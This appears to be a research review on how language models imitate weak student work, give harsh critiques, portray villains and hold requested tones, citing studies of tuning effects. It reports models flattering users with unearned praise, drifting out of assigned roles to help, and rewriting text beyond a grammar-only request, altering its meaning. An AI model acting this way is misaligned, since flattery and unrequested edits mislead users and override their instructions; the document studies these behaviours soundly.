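Raters' preferences can't have influenced this stage, since the models were learning from real pupils' essays and an automated scorer. Earlier tuning may explain some of the lack of errors. Another possible cause is that any particular misspelling is improbable, so a model that tends to choose probable words will usually avoid it, especially after reinforcement learning. The problem nearly disappeared at high target scores, where real writers make fewer mistakes. There, the fine-tuned model's rate of grammatical errors was 5% below the real rate, compared with 84% below for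 weak essays.

Training on explicitly marked errors may help. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on learners' texts in which annotators had labelled the mistakes. The model's essays had broadly the same mix of errors as real learners' essays at the same level, but not the same number.

### Closer instructions

Human raters have judged prompted essays more favourably. Wolfe and Barber (2026), in *Calibrating Generative AI to Produce Realistic Essays for Data Augmentation*, took 96 real essays by ninth-grade pupils, 24 at each of four marks, and had a GPT model imitate each one. In their most successful method, the model compared the target essay with another that had earned the same mark and made detailed notes that specified the number of words, complex sentences and errors of each kind. It then wrote a new essay from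 those notes in a fresh conversation.

Experienced raters marked these imitations and the real essays without knowing which were which. Their marks for the imitations agreed with the original essays' marks at a weighted kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.75 when they marked the originals. They also guessed that pupils had written 75% of the imitations and 74% of the real essays, so they could not tell the two apart.

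This was an easier task than the one Do and colleagues set, because each imitation had a real essay to follow. To do the same, a teacher would need a set of marked C-grade essays, not just a marking scheme. The result nevertheless shows that a finished model can write convincingly weak prose if the instructions describe the weakness closely enough. Another of Wolfe and Barber's methods, which gave the model 24 real essays with the same mark, generally made the writing too weak. The resulting essays scored below the originals at every mark except the lowest.

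Language models have also succeeded at writing flawed programs. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked five models for programs that would run but contained one plausible error of logic. Two annotators examined 401 programs, about half of them by students, without knowing the source, and the researchers concluded that the artificial errors were functionally indistinguishable from real ones. The models' errors were less like the students' on the problems that students had struggled with most. One mistake in an otherwise sound program is also easier to fake than an essay in which the thesis, the evidence and the sentences are all a little weak.

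### Models that know too much

Prose style does not affect scores on a reading test with fixed answers. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used such a test to compare six models with Norwegian primary-school pupils. The data contained more than 71,000 answers from 2,359 pupils, who got 69% right in the half used for comparison. The models were told to answer as a typical fifth-grader and warned that the student "may not always answer correctly", but they scored between 96% and 98.5%. The more capable models were the worst imitators because they got nearly everything right.

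The request itself may explain part of this. The models answered one question at a time, and on most questions the pupils' most common answer was correct. A model that always gave the typical pupil's answer would therefore score well above 69% while following the prompt exactly. Balog and Bakken also told two models to get only about two in three answers right. The instruction had little effect on Llama 3.3, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within about 7 percentage points of the pupils' average.

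Limiting what the models could retain worked better. Each model read the text and wrote down at most four facts. The researchers then removed the text and had the model answer from those facts alone. The gap between models and pupils fell from 27–30 percentage points to 3–13. When the models could see the question before choosing two facts, the gap stayed at 23–28 points. In a test on two models, keeping four facts at random from a list of twelve worked about as well as keeping the four most important. The improvement seems to have come simply from the models having less information.

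Even then, the questions that were hard for the models differed from those that were hard for the pupils. The rank correlation of question difficulty was 0.85 between the two halves of the pupil data, but only 0.20 to 0.37 between the memory-limited models and the pupils. When Balog and Bakken changed correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average matched, the correlation fell below 0.1. This resembles adding surface errors to an essay, which gives about the right number of mistakes but puts them in the wrong places.

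Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a "competence paradox" in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. Developers train a model to be broadly capable, then ask it to behave like someone who knows only part of the subject. They argue that a model cannot "unknow" a method it has learned, so its mistakes tend to be superficial departures from an expert's reasoning, whereas a real misconception affects every problem to which it applies. They want developers to specify what the simulated student knows, which misconceptions cause the errors, and whether instruction changes either. Their argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and they treat the model's knowledge and its training to correct itself as parts of one problem.

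Language models do not always follow even a detailed specification. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated young learners, each with a written profile of knowledge and misconceptions. One simulated pupil, Raphael, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, so he should say that 325 minus 30 is 315. In one conversation he gave the correct answer, 295. Knowledge or methods beyond the profile accounted for 67% of the breaches in this subtraction task, 55% in a science task and 37% in a first-grade addition task. In a smaller share of breaches, the pupil recognised a mistake that he was supposed to believe in. The researchers selected conversations that contained at least one breach, so these figures do not show how common breaches are.

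They then replayed situations in which a simulated pupil had shown too much knowledge. The original model, GPT-5.3-chat, repeated the error in 62% of the subtraction cases when it saw only the teacher's question, and in 70% to 90% when it also saw the conversation. A teacher's repeated probing may draw out the right answer, or the model may prioritize helping the teacher over staying in character. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) addresses the second possibility by measuring whether simulated students change their answers only when feedback addresses their misconception, or also when it is generic or irrelevant. Training improved this selectivity by up to 0.555 on the paper's scale.

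More capable models generally stuck to the profiles better, the opposite of what Balog and Bakken found. The instructions may explain the difference. "Act like a typical fifth-grader" does not specify which questions the pupil would get wrong, while Raphael's profile gives a rule that a stronger model can apply more reliably. In conversations, however, GPT-5.5 broke the profile slightly more often when it reasoned at length than when it did not reason at all.

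A model may not need to suppress its knowledge if it can use that knowledge to predict the student's mistake. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a model describe a learner in the third person, predict whether and where that learner would go wrong on the next question, and then write an answer within those limits. In one question, the pupil had to find the average speed of a walk made at 10 metres a minute one way and 15 on the way back. Using this method, the model predicted that the pupil would average the two speeds and answer 12.5. The real pupil did get the question wrong, but the same model gave the correct answer, 12, under each of three role-playing prompts.

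Across three sets of school questions, the difference between the real and simulated spread of scores was 2.4 to 8.4 times smaller when the model was asked to predict a learner's work than with the best role-playing prompt. The model was the same throughout, so its tuning had not removed its ability to produce realistic mistakes. Jiang and colleagues traced most of the gain to having the model explicitly predict what the learner could do at each step, rather than to changing "act as" to "predict" in the prompt.

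### Whether preference tuning is responsible

Do and colleagues suggest that models struggle to write weak prose on request because developers have tuned them to be fluent and correct. This is a hypothesis, and they prompted only models that had already been tuned. The other studies of simulated students have much the same limitation, and none of them tests whether a model that fails to write a C-grade essay could still recognize one. Safety training is an unlikely cause, since a school essay with a weak thesis is harmless.

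Some of the results fit poorly with a simple preference for polish. A model reluctant to make mistakes should make too few, but Claude made too many. In one of Jiang and colleagues' datasets, simulated pupils got about 50% of the questions right, while the real pupils got 83%. In another, the simulated pupils scored about 82% and the real ones 39%. Both errors look more like ignorance of the particular pupils than a consistent preference for excellence.

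Reproducing someone's mistakes is also hard in tasks where polish hardly matters. In *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 predicted a particular chess player's next move 23% of the time, while a model trained on other players' games and then on that player's own was right 51% of the time. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), a model solved 92% of a set of maths questions but reproduced students' wrong answers only 66% of the time, so a model that knows the right answer may still not predict which wrong one a student will choose.

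Studies that compare models before and after tuning have looked at writing other than student work, and much of their evidence implicates the tuning. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, had seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions continue real conversations as the human speaker. The base models predicted what people wrote more accurately and kept more of its variety. The tuned models assigned much lower probability to human text than to their own. Similarly, in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall to the stylistic range of human writing.

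Base models have their own faults, such as straying from the subject. Kang and colleagues got the best results by having a base model write several candidates and a tuned model choose one without rewriting it. A teacher might get usable C-grade essays this way if the tuned model chose the essay closest to a C rather than the best one.

The largest comparison is Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart's *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), which tests 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games. Base models predicted the decisions better in 213 of 235 comparisons. They kept their advantage when both models received identical plain text and when the prompt told them to predict what a person would do. Unlike in Jiang and colleagues' more elaborate procedure, asking for a prediction did not make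 up for the effects of tuning in this setting.

But the tuned models did better on games played only once, by about four to one, and on choices between lotteries, by about two to one. The researchers' explanation is that tuning shifts predictions towards what people ought to do, which helps when people do roughly that and hurts when they bluff, retaliate or hold a grudge. It is unclear which case a C-grade essay resembles. Such an essay falls short of the standard by definition, which suggests that tuning would hurt. But a pupil writes it alone and in one go, and base models did better in the games only as the players built up a history with each other.

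These comparisons also treat all training after the base model, including supervised fine-tuning, as one step. The evidence therefore supports blaming post-training for some of models' difficulty in imitating people, but it does not isolate the effect of raters' preferences. Nobody has yet run the comparison on essays meant to earn a mediocre grade.

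## Tests of language models asked for harsh criticism and convincing villains

A novelist who wants a blunt review needs the model to judge the manuscript correctly and state the verdict without padding. A model might do only one of these. It can call a book dull and lazy but miss that the second half has no plot. A courteous review, meanwhile, can explain why no agent will read past chapter three. The novelist needs the severity of the criticism to match the faults in the work, which a harsh tone doesn't guarantee.

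Few researchers have asked models for harsh reviews. Most have asked for ordinary feedback or advice and examined how critical it was, which tests how models behave by default rather than how well they follow a request for harshness.

### Missing the main fault

Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, tested whether models notice problems in fiction. They made three damaged versions of each of 326 very short stories: one machine-translated into German and back ten times, one with two neighbouring sentences swapped, and one with a sentence missing. With the originals, this made about 1,300 stories. Eight models gave feedback, with instructions to call a story perfect if it had no problems. Three people judged each of 1,920 pieces of feedback on scales from 0 to 1.

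The models are now old, and GPT-4 did best. Its suggestions scored 0.83 for whether they would improve the story and 0.76 for fixing its biggest problem, but only 0.59 for repairing the deliberate damage. It also called about a quarter of the stories perfect, and 60% of those were damaged. Gemini 1.5 Pro was more willing to criticise and called only 7% perfect, but its suggestions scored only 0.50 for repairing the damage.

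Rashkin and colleagues also varied the prompt. The scores below are averages over all eight models.

| Prompt | Would improve the story | Would fix the biggest problem |
|---|---|---|
| Find the one problem, in one sentence | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Give one sentence of feedback | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Give a bulleted list of feedback | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| The same, with a list of possible kinds of problem | 0.75 | 0.72 |

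The lists had an advantage because a model that makes six suggestions has six chances to include the important one. The two single-sentence prompts are a fairer comparison, and the more direct one did worse. A novelist who demands to know the one thing wrong with a manuscript may therefore get a less reliable answer than one who asks for a list. The averages include two weak models that often failed to produce usable feedback, so newer models may not share this problem.

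None of the prompts asked for harshness, and the annotators did not rate tone. They also agreed only moderately on whether a suggestion addressed a story's biggest problem. The scores for repairing the damage are more reliable because the annotators could compare the damaged story with the original, but a missing sentence in a very short story is a very different problem from a slow middle section in a novel.

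### Praise and reassurance by default

Agostini and Picasso (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, had seven models from 2024 mark 35 group projects in which trainee teachers redesigned lessons that had gone badly. Every model praised all 35 projects, and none corrected errors in more than five.

The method can't establish that this is flattery. A single approving phrase was enough to count as praise, and a fair marker could find something to like in all 35 projects. The category for corrected errors mostly covered formal slips such as spelling, and the models criticised the approach of most projects, in one case all 35. The prompt also called for ordinary feedback, in the form of constructive suggestions from an impartial lecturer. GPT-4o, which coded the feedback, was one of the seven models tested.

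Whether praise is excessive depends on what it is for and who receives it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, built this into their measure. They compare the praise in a response, P, with the praise the situation warrants, W:

$$X=\max(0,\;P-W),\qquad W=\alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0+\beta_1(V-E)\big)$$

V is the quality of what the user contributed, E is the quality expected from that person, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps W between 0 and α. "Great work" is excessive praise for an engineer who solves an easy sum, because the engineer has done no better than expected, but it is not excessive for a five-year-old who does the same. The researchers calculated this separately for praise of the person, the effort and the result, and set α and the two β values (unrelated to optimisation strength) to fit their own judgements of real responses. Two experienced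 schoolteachers who had not seen the method agreed only moderately with those judgements, as one might expect with a question of taste.

By this measure, 12% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses and 32% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's contained excessive praise. The rates varied widely by subject. Claude's was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 42% on moral reasoning. In one example, when a teacher offered the meaningless statement that "the universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude praised its "poetic, contemplative quality". Manuscripts, like moral questions, have no answer key, so the novelist has more reason to worry about excessive praise than a chemistry student does.

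The models' praise also barely followed merit. Vennemeyer and colleagues ranked the exchanges by how much praise they warranted and split them into ten groups. For GPT-5.4, warranted praise rose about 200-fold from the bottom group to the top, while actual praise rose about fourfold. When the user added "What do you think?", the share of GPT-5.4's responses with excessive praise rose from 7% to 15%, although the user's contribution was the same. That question invites an assessment but doesn't ask for a harsh one. The measure can detect flattery, but it ignores praise that falls short of what someone deserves, so a model that insulted every user would get a perfect score without being an accurate reviewer.

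Models show a similar default when they give personal advice. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) classifies replies by whether they soothe or challenge, and by whether they help people face the facts and make their own decision. A "Healer" soothes and helps, a "Stoic" challenges and helps, an "Enabler" comforts but leaves an illusion in place, and a "Doomer" is harsh and offers no way forward. A "Technician" gives neutral, practical help.

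An LLM judge classed 46% of highly rated human replies to 1,280 Reddit requests for advice as Healers. For GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the figure was between 91% and nearly 100%. Kumar and colleagues call this persona collapse because one approach replaces nearly all the others that people use. Upvoted Reddit comments are a poor standard of good advice, but the models were reassuring people in situations as different as moral disputes and practical problems.

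Kumar and colleagues also tested versions of a small Olmo 3 model saved at successive stages of training, one of the few before-and-after comparisons of softness. The share of Healer replies was 27% in the base model, 70% after supervised fine-tuning, 78% after DPO and 74% in the finished model. Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, as did most of the loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues measured in Olmo 3. Raters' choices may therefore again be the smaller cause. The prompts asked only for advice, so these figures also describe the model's default behavior.

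### Asking for more severity

When researchers have pushed models to be more severe, the models have mostly become stricter with everyone and shown little sign of better judgement. In the largest test, *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 7,083 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, under ten prompts. The researchers then compared its ratings with the human reviewers' averages on a ten-point scale.

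One set of prompts became stricter in steps. Guidance about selectivity included an instruction to choose the lower rating when in doubt. A further step added past score patterns and an instruction to form a preliminary rating, then usually subtract about a point, or up to two for papers with noticeable weaknesses.

| Instructions | Average rating above the human average | Rank correlation with humans |
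|---|---|---|
| Before the guidance on selectivity | 1.46 | 0.377 |
| With the guidance on selectivity | 0.20 | 0.387 |
| With past scores and the instruction to mark down | 0.05 | 0.321 |

The strictest prompt brought the average score almost exactly into line with the human average, but it separated good papers from bad ones less well. Subtracting the same amount from every score would also correct the average, without changing the order of the papers. When Qin and colleagues added the guidance on selectivity, the typical error on a single paper fell from 1.58 points to 0.94, but much of that drop could come from the general lowering of scores. Of the ten prompts, the standard review prompt gave the best ranking. Human reviewers often disagree, which limits how high any of these correlations could go, but it does not explain why marking papers down made the ranking worse.

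*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that GPT-5-mini inflated its ratings of weaker papers but stayed closer to the human reviewers on stronger ones. This could happen without any leniency, because a model that can't tell good work from bad will tend to score everything near the middle, which overrates the worst papers. Whatever the cause, the weaker a novelist's manuscript, the more the model would overrate it.

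Severity can also lead a model to find faults that aren't there. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, studied assistants that keep notes about their users between conversations. In the first conversation, a user described a setback caused by lax feedback, such as someone approving a report without checking it, and complained of being reassured instead of corrected. The model wrote itself a note, and in a new conversation with that note loaded, it judged work the user presented.

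Without a note asking for harsh criticism, five Claude models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of a set of 40 sound arguments. With one, the figure rose to 65% for Sonnet 5, 61% for Opus 4.7 and 54% for Fable 5. All five also gave lower grades to fully correct mathematical proofs. When the user's poem was the better of two, Opus 4.7 preferred it 55% of the time without a note and 24% with one. Notes asking for kindness had the opposite effect. With one, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22%.

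The proofs provide the clearest evidence because the researchers compared the grades directly with known answers, without an LLM judge. But Liang and colleagues' main tests of the demanding notes used sound or strong work, so they don't show how many more real errors a suspicious model would catch. A critic who raises more false alarms may still be preferable to one who misses serious faults. The users also hadn't asked for severe criticism of the work being judged. Their earlier complaint had become a general rule, and about 92% of the demanding notes contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work. A novelist who types "be brutal" gives such a rule directly and could get the same invented faults, but the tests didn't include that exact instruction.

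Kumar and colleagues found that more challenge can just mean more rudeness. They trained the finished Olmo model to imitate human replies, which restored the human range of approaches. But in the 199 situations where the human had offered constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of the imitations were Doomers, meaning harsh but unhelpful. In a blind comparison, 178 people experienced in giving advice ranked each imitation above the original model's reply only about a quarter of the time. The result held when they ranked the replies by how much they would help in the longer term, so a dislike of discomfort does not fully explain it.

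The same researchers came closer to testing a request for bluntness when they gave the original model a description of the approach the human had taken, including how challenging it was. The model made six attempts at each situation. Without the description, at least one attempt was a constructive challenge in about 8% of the situations that called for one. With the description, this rose to about 22%.

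Kumar and colleagues also looked for signs that the model could detect when a challenge was appropriate. A simple classifier that read the model's internal state just before it replied identified 75% of the situations that called for constructive challenge, but the model's replies offered such a challenge in only 5% of them. That looks like a "won't" failure in Dierking and colleagues' sense. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because a classifier given just the words of the post, before the model had processed them, did nearly as well across all types of situation. The information may have been present in the model without affecting its reply.

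### Training models to criticise

Standards for judging criticism can count against a blunt review. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) includes instructions for a judge that compares two critiques, and one criterion is a respectful tone without "condescension or harshness". The criteria make no exception for writers who ask for bluntness, so a blunt critique would be at a disadvantage even when requested. It could still win on the other criteria, which include accuracy and thoroughness.

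Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, left tone out of the reward. They trained three small reward models on the human ratings that Rashkin and colleagues had collected, and rewarded a language model with the average of three scores:

$$R=\tfrac{1}{3}\,(r_{\text{priority}}+r_{\text{specificity}}+r_{\text{actionability}})$$

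Priority measures whether the feedback addresses the story's most serious problem, specificity measures whether it applies to this story in particular, and actionability measures whether following it would improve the story. No one had to supply model answers or revised stories.

Five native English speakers with writing or editing experience then rated 600 pieces of feedback from 1 to 5.

| Source of feedback | Addresses the main problem | Would improve the story | Constructive overall |
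|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B before this training | 4.23 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Rewarded on all three scores | 4.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
| Rewarded on actionability alone | 4.45 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

A small model can thus learn to give more useful criticism than a large general-purpose one. Training on all three rewards raised the reward model's score for priority from 0.67 to 0.93 on Rashkin and colleagues' stories, but the human ratings in the column on the main problem, which cover a wider set of stories, hardly changed. The model may have learned what the reward model tends to score highly, such as describing a fault as critical, more than how to find the worst fault. The reward model for priority was also the least accurate of the three, with a correlation of 0.54 with human ratings. Rewarding actionability alone worked better, perhaps because a suggestion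 that would improve a story has to address something wrong with it.

This feedback is still not what the novelist asked for. A reward for improvements favours a list of repairs. It does not encourage the model to say that the book isn't ready, or that its premise doesn't work and no repair will help, though that may be the right answer. Stahl and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not reward factual accuracy separately, although the raters gave the lowest possible mark to only 2.8% of the feedback from their approach.

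Kumar and colleagues tried to make a model's advice less soft by teaching it to match humans' approach without copying their wording. They first trained the model on its own replies, selecting those whose approach best matched the human's, and then rewarded general quality. According to two LLM judges, the resulting model pushed back on 51% of the posts that warranted it and 6% of those that didn't. The models that imitated human wording pushed back slightly more often when it was warranted, but also on 12% to 15% of the posts that didn't warrant it.

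In a second study, 159 people compared this model's replies with the original's. They chose this model's in 49.5% of comparisons when judging what the person seeking advice would want immediately, and in 56.3% when judging what would help in the longer term. Preference tuning based only on the first measure would not have favored the more challenging model. The raters also thought its replies were somewhat more likely to do harm, which the LLM judges had not predicted. However, the raters were judging advice meant for other people, and nobody followed up with those who had asked for help.

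### Antagonism by consent

Some people want an AI model to be unpleasant for its own sake. Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Antagonistic AI*, argue that developers have confused being helpful with being polite and agreeable. They partly blame preference tuning, because raters judge a response by how it feels at the time, not by the good it does later. They note that people already seek antagonism in debate, drama, sport and some kinds of therapy. An AI model that disagrees, interrupts or insults might help users build resilience or test their ideas, or make them laugh.

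The researchers first tried this themselves, prompting models to act as "Debbie Downer", who harshly criticises every idea. One of them found it useful for brainstorming and kept using it. They then ran a workshop where 17 people designed imaginary products, including one that plays a hostile relative so that young people can rehearse coming out. These uses don't depend on the harshness being deserved. A critic who attacks every idea can help someone practise defending a good one, but can't show which ideas are bad. The novelist could use Debbie Downer to prepare for hostile reviewers, but not to decide whether the book is finished.

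Cai and colleagues set three conditions. Users must consent after a thorough briefing and be able to stop at any time. The system must suit the context, including the user's state of mind, which can change from day to day. The framing must make the purpose clear, for instance by presenting the hostility as a role. They also want firm limits on what consent covers, so that someone who agrees to have their ideas attacked has not agreed to attacks on their identity.

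One objection is that consent protects vulnerable users poorly. Someone in distress may ask for cruelty and be hurt by it, and they can press a stop button only after receiving the insult. Cai and colleagues largely accept this. They say that people can suffer psychological harm even after a full briefing, that technology can't reliably measure a person's readiness, and that children need separate protection. In one worrying example from their own trials, Llama 2 told one of them that giving up smoking was "a stupid idea". They present no controlled evidence that antagonistic systems help anyone, and say that controlled studies still have to be done.

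The objection is much stronger against personal insults than against a severe review of a manuscript, because the novelist has asked for criticism of the book and knows its purpose. Some writers would still take the review badly, which is a reason to avoid criticizing the writer personally. But softening the verdict without saying so would leave the novelist to learn it later from a series of rejections.

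Cai and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to attack a draft of their own paper as antagonistically as it could. Its criticisms were that the draft treated the ethics too lightly and lacked evidence of any benefit. The researchers were defensive at first, then revised the paper. This is only an anecdote, but in it a finished model followed a request for harsh criticism and made points that the researchers thought were right.

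### Villains on a moral scale

To play a villain, a model has to speak as someone whose values it would normally reject. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Too Good to be Bad* with Moral RolePlay, a benchmark of 800 characters in scenes drawn from fiction, with 200 characters at each of four moral levels: moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists who put themselves first without wishing others harm, and villains such as the sadistic boy king Joffrey Baratheon. Each of 18 models received a character profile and a scene, and was told to play the part as an expert actor.

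An LLM judge then listed every point at which the performance departed from the character, and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The score was

$$S=5-0.5\,D-0.1\,D_m+0.15\,T$$

D is the total of the severities, D_m is the largest of them, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the greater chance of error in longer dialogues. If Joffrey speaks four times and the judge finds one fault of severity 3 and one of severity 1, the score is 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6, or 3.3.

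Averaged over the models, the scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Changing the prompt from third person to first or letting models reason before answering made almost no difference. Under the scoring formula, the 0.59 gap between paragons and villains equals little more than one extra minor fault per character. Four fewer turns of dialogue would lower a score by the same amount, so a model could score that much lower on villains just by giving them fewer lines, even if they were equally convincing.

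Models sometimes failed by making villains too openly hostile rather than too mild. In one scene from a fantasy novel, the manipulative queen Maeve tries to charm her way into the tower of the suspicious king Erawan. GLM-4.6, the best model at villains, wrote a tense exchange full of "subtle provocations". Claude Opus 4.1 had the two shout insults at each other while Erawan threatened violence. Its villains were ruder than the originals but less dangerous, much as the advice models had become harsher without becoming more useful.

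### Whether safety training is to blame

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training. They stress the high penalties for villains described as hypocritical, deceitful or selfish, traits that conflict with being an honest and helpful assistant. They also suggest that safety training may punish deceptive language more than plain aggression, which would explain why Opus 4.1 had villains shout instead of scheme.

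The scores don't establish that rules against harmful content are responsible. The biggest fall, 0.43, is between flawed but good characters and egoists, and scores fall only another 0.09 between egoists and malicious characters. One would expect such rules to cause most of the trouble with characters who want to hurt people, since a vain or grasping character breaks no safety rule. A general preference for agreeable characters, learned from raters, would fit the pattern at least as well. So would lack of skill, because a self-serving character often says one thing while wanting another, which is harder to write than open kindness or open rage.

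Some of the trait scores also fit the explanation poorly. The average penalty was 3.33 for villains described as cruel and 3.39 for those described as manipulative, but 3.74 for the 23 described as loyal, a trait that hardly conflicts with safety training. Perhaps villains with a redeeming quality are harder for models to portray because the combination is complicated.

The ranking of models is only weak evidence that safety training makes models worse at portraying villains. Yi and colleagues stress that Claude models, which they consider strongly safety-trained, ranked much lower for villains than in a public ranking of general chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 10th of 18 for villains and Opus 4.1 came 16th. But DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max ranked below both, and the comparison doesn't measure how much safety training any model had.

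Another weakness is the judge, since models trained to be pleasant may be poor at recognising how a convincing villain behaves, and may penalise a good performance for being wicked in an unexpected way. In the scene with Maeve, the judge took four points off GLM-4.6's version because Maeve impersonated Erawan's brother, labelling this reckless and slightly out of character. In the novel, she changes shape to impersonate two other people in the same scene. Having the judge score the novelists' own dialogue would help. If Joffrey's original lines also scored below Valjean's, at least part of the gap would come from the judging.

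Most importantly, all 18 models were finished assistants. Without comparing models before and after each stage of training, the test cannot separate the effects of safety training from those of preference tuning or a lack of skill. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking does not show how well a current model would play a villain such as Joffrey.

One detail does favour an explanation based on morality over one based on skill. Six of the flawed but good characters were described as manipulative, and their average penalty was 3.06, compared with 3.42 for manipulative egoists. If models can write manipulation for a good cause but not for a selfish one, they have the skill, and something else limits how well they portray egoists. Six characters are too few to settle the question, and even a clear result would not show whether safety rules or raters' preference for decent people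 caused the difference.

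## Evidence from products in use: plain prose, tone and what users reward

In most laboratory tests, researchers write the prompts and the exchange ends after one reply. Products in use provide evidence about what happens to people's own writing, whether an instruction lasts through a long conversation, and which answers users rate highly. They provide less evidence about causes, because companies usually change several things at once and rarely publish a comparison with an untuned model.

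### Edits that go beyond the request

The manager of the block of flats might write the water notice and ask a model only to correct it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested requests like this on 86 essays about self-driving cars. University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised them in response to an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from general revision to correcting only the grammar.

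Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. One student had written that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits but kept the student's conclusion, so the argument no longer made sense.

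The expert's comments could call for better evidence or reasoning, which conflicts with an instruction to fix only the grammar. This conflict can't fully explain the results, because the models changed the emotional language even more without the comments. In general revisions, positive words rose by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, so the models didn't simply make the essays more cheerful. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training for broad approval may produce text that most people find convincing, like a written form of clickbait. They tested only finished models, so this explanation remains a guess.

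They also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, randomly assigning 45 to write without a language model and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini available. Of the 55, 28 generated little or none of their text with it, and the rest relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without a model. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than that group did, but were about as satisfied with them, so a developer who measured only satisfaction would have missed these differences.

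However, the participants chose how much to use the model. Those with weak opinions may have been more willing to let it write the essay, which would produce more neutral essays even if the model itself didn't make them more neutral. The revision experiment avoids this problem because it compares different revisions of the same drafts.

### Measuring stock prose

Models can also fall into mannerisms when they write from scratch. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, had 18 models write emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat messages for 112 tasks. They collected up to ten attempts per task from each model, 19,928 outputs in all, and combined four measures into a score:

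$$S=0.35\,C+0.30\,T+0.20\,R+0.15\,L$$

C measures how far outputs exceed the length the task allowed, and T measures how often a model's attempts at the same task begin with the same five words. R measures how much more uniform the model's paragraph lengths are than those in human writing, and L measures how much the model overuses stock constructions from a fixed list. Each score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is worse. Where the human texts had no usable paragraphs, the researchers dropped R and rescaled the other weights.

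| Model | Repeated openings | Stock constructions | Excess length | Uniform paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 91.2 | 43.2 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.8 | 35.5 | 17.8 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56.3 | 27.1 | 3.6 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.8 | 43.0 | 19.2 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 8.0 | 12.6 |

Mistral Large had the worst overall score, 40.6, and Kimi K2.6 the best, 21.1. When Roongta and colleagues tried 500 random sets of weights, Mistral Large stayed last in 97% of them and Kimi stayed first in 58%, but none preserved the full order of the 18 models. The middle of the ranking is so unstable because models there have different faults, as the table shows. GPT-5.4 Mini seldom runs too long but often repeats its openings, while DeepSeek V4 Pro does the reverse, so their order depends on which fault gets more weight.

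The kind of writing matters as well. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored best on emails and workplace chat, Muse Spark 1.1 on essays, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on social posts. DeepSeek's score ranged from 13.5 on chat to 40.4 on social posts, partly because the researchers scored the four kinds of writing differently.

The length measure is the most useful one for the manager because each task specified a length, so the measure tests whether the model followed an instruction. Every model's median output was under the limit. DeepSeek's high score came largely from three replies of more than 2,000 words to a prompt that asked for 25 to 70. An explicit limit usually works, but in rare cases a model exceeds it by a wide margin.

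The other measures are a poor guide to plainness. Ten versions of a notice about the water should probably begin the same way, but *SlopBench* would penalise them for it. Visitors to a website also picked the "sloppier" output from each of a series of pairs, and the rank correlation between their choices and the *SlopBench* score was close to zero, though there were too few votes to establish whether the two really disagree. Despite familiar complaints about AI prose, the typical model used "delve" and "hope this email finds you" no more often than the human texts did. All the models did use far more dashes.

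### Instructions that wear off

A model that starts in the requested tone may not keep it. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models played sarcastic or cold characters for 100 turns. The sarcastic characters became less adversarial, especially with the DeepSeek and GPT models, and the cold ones became warmer and more human-like with all three. Each model moved towards its own default behaviour.

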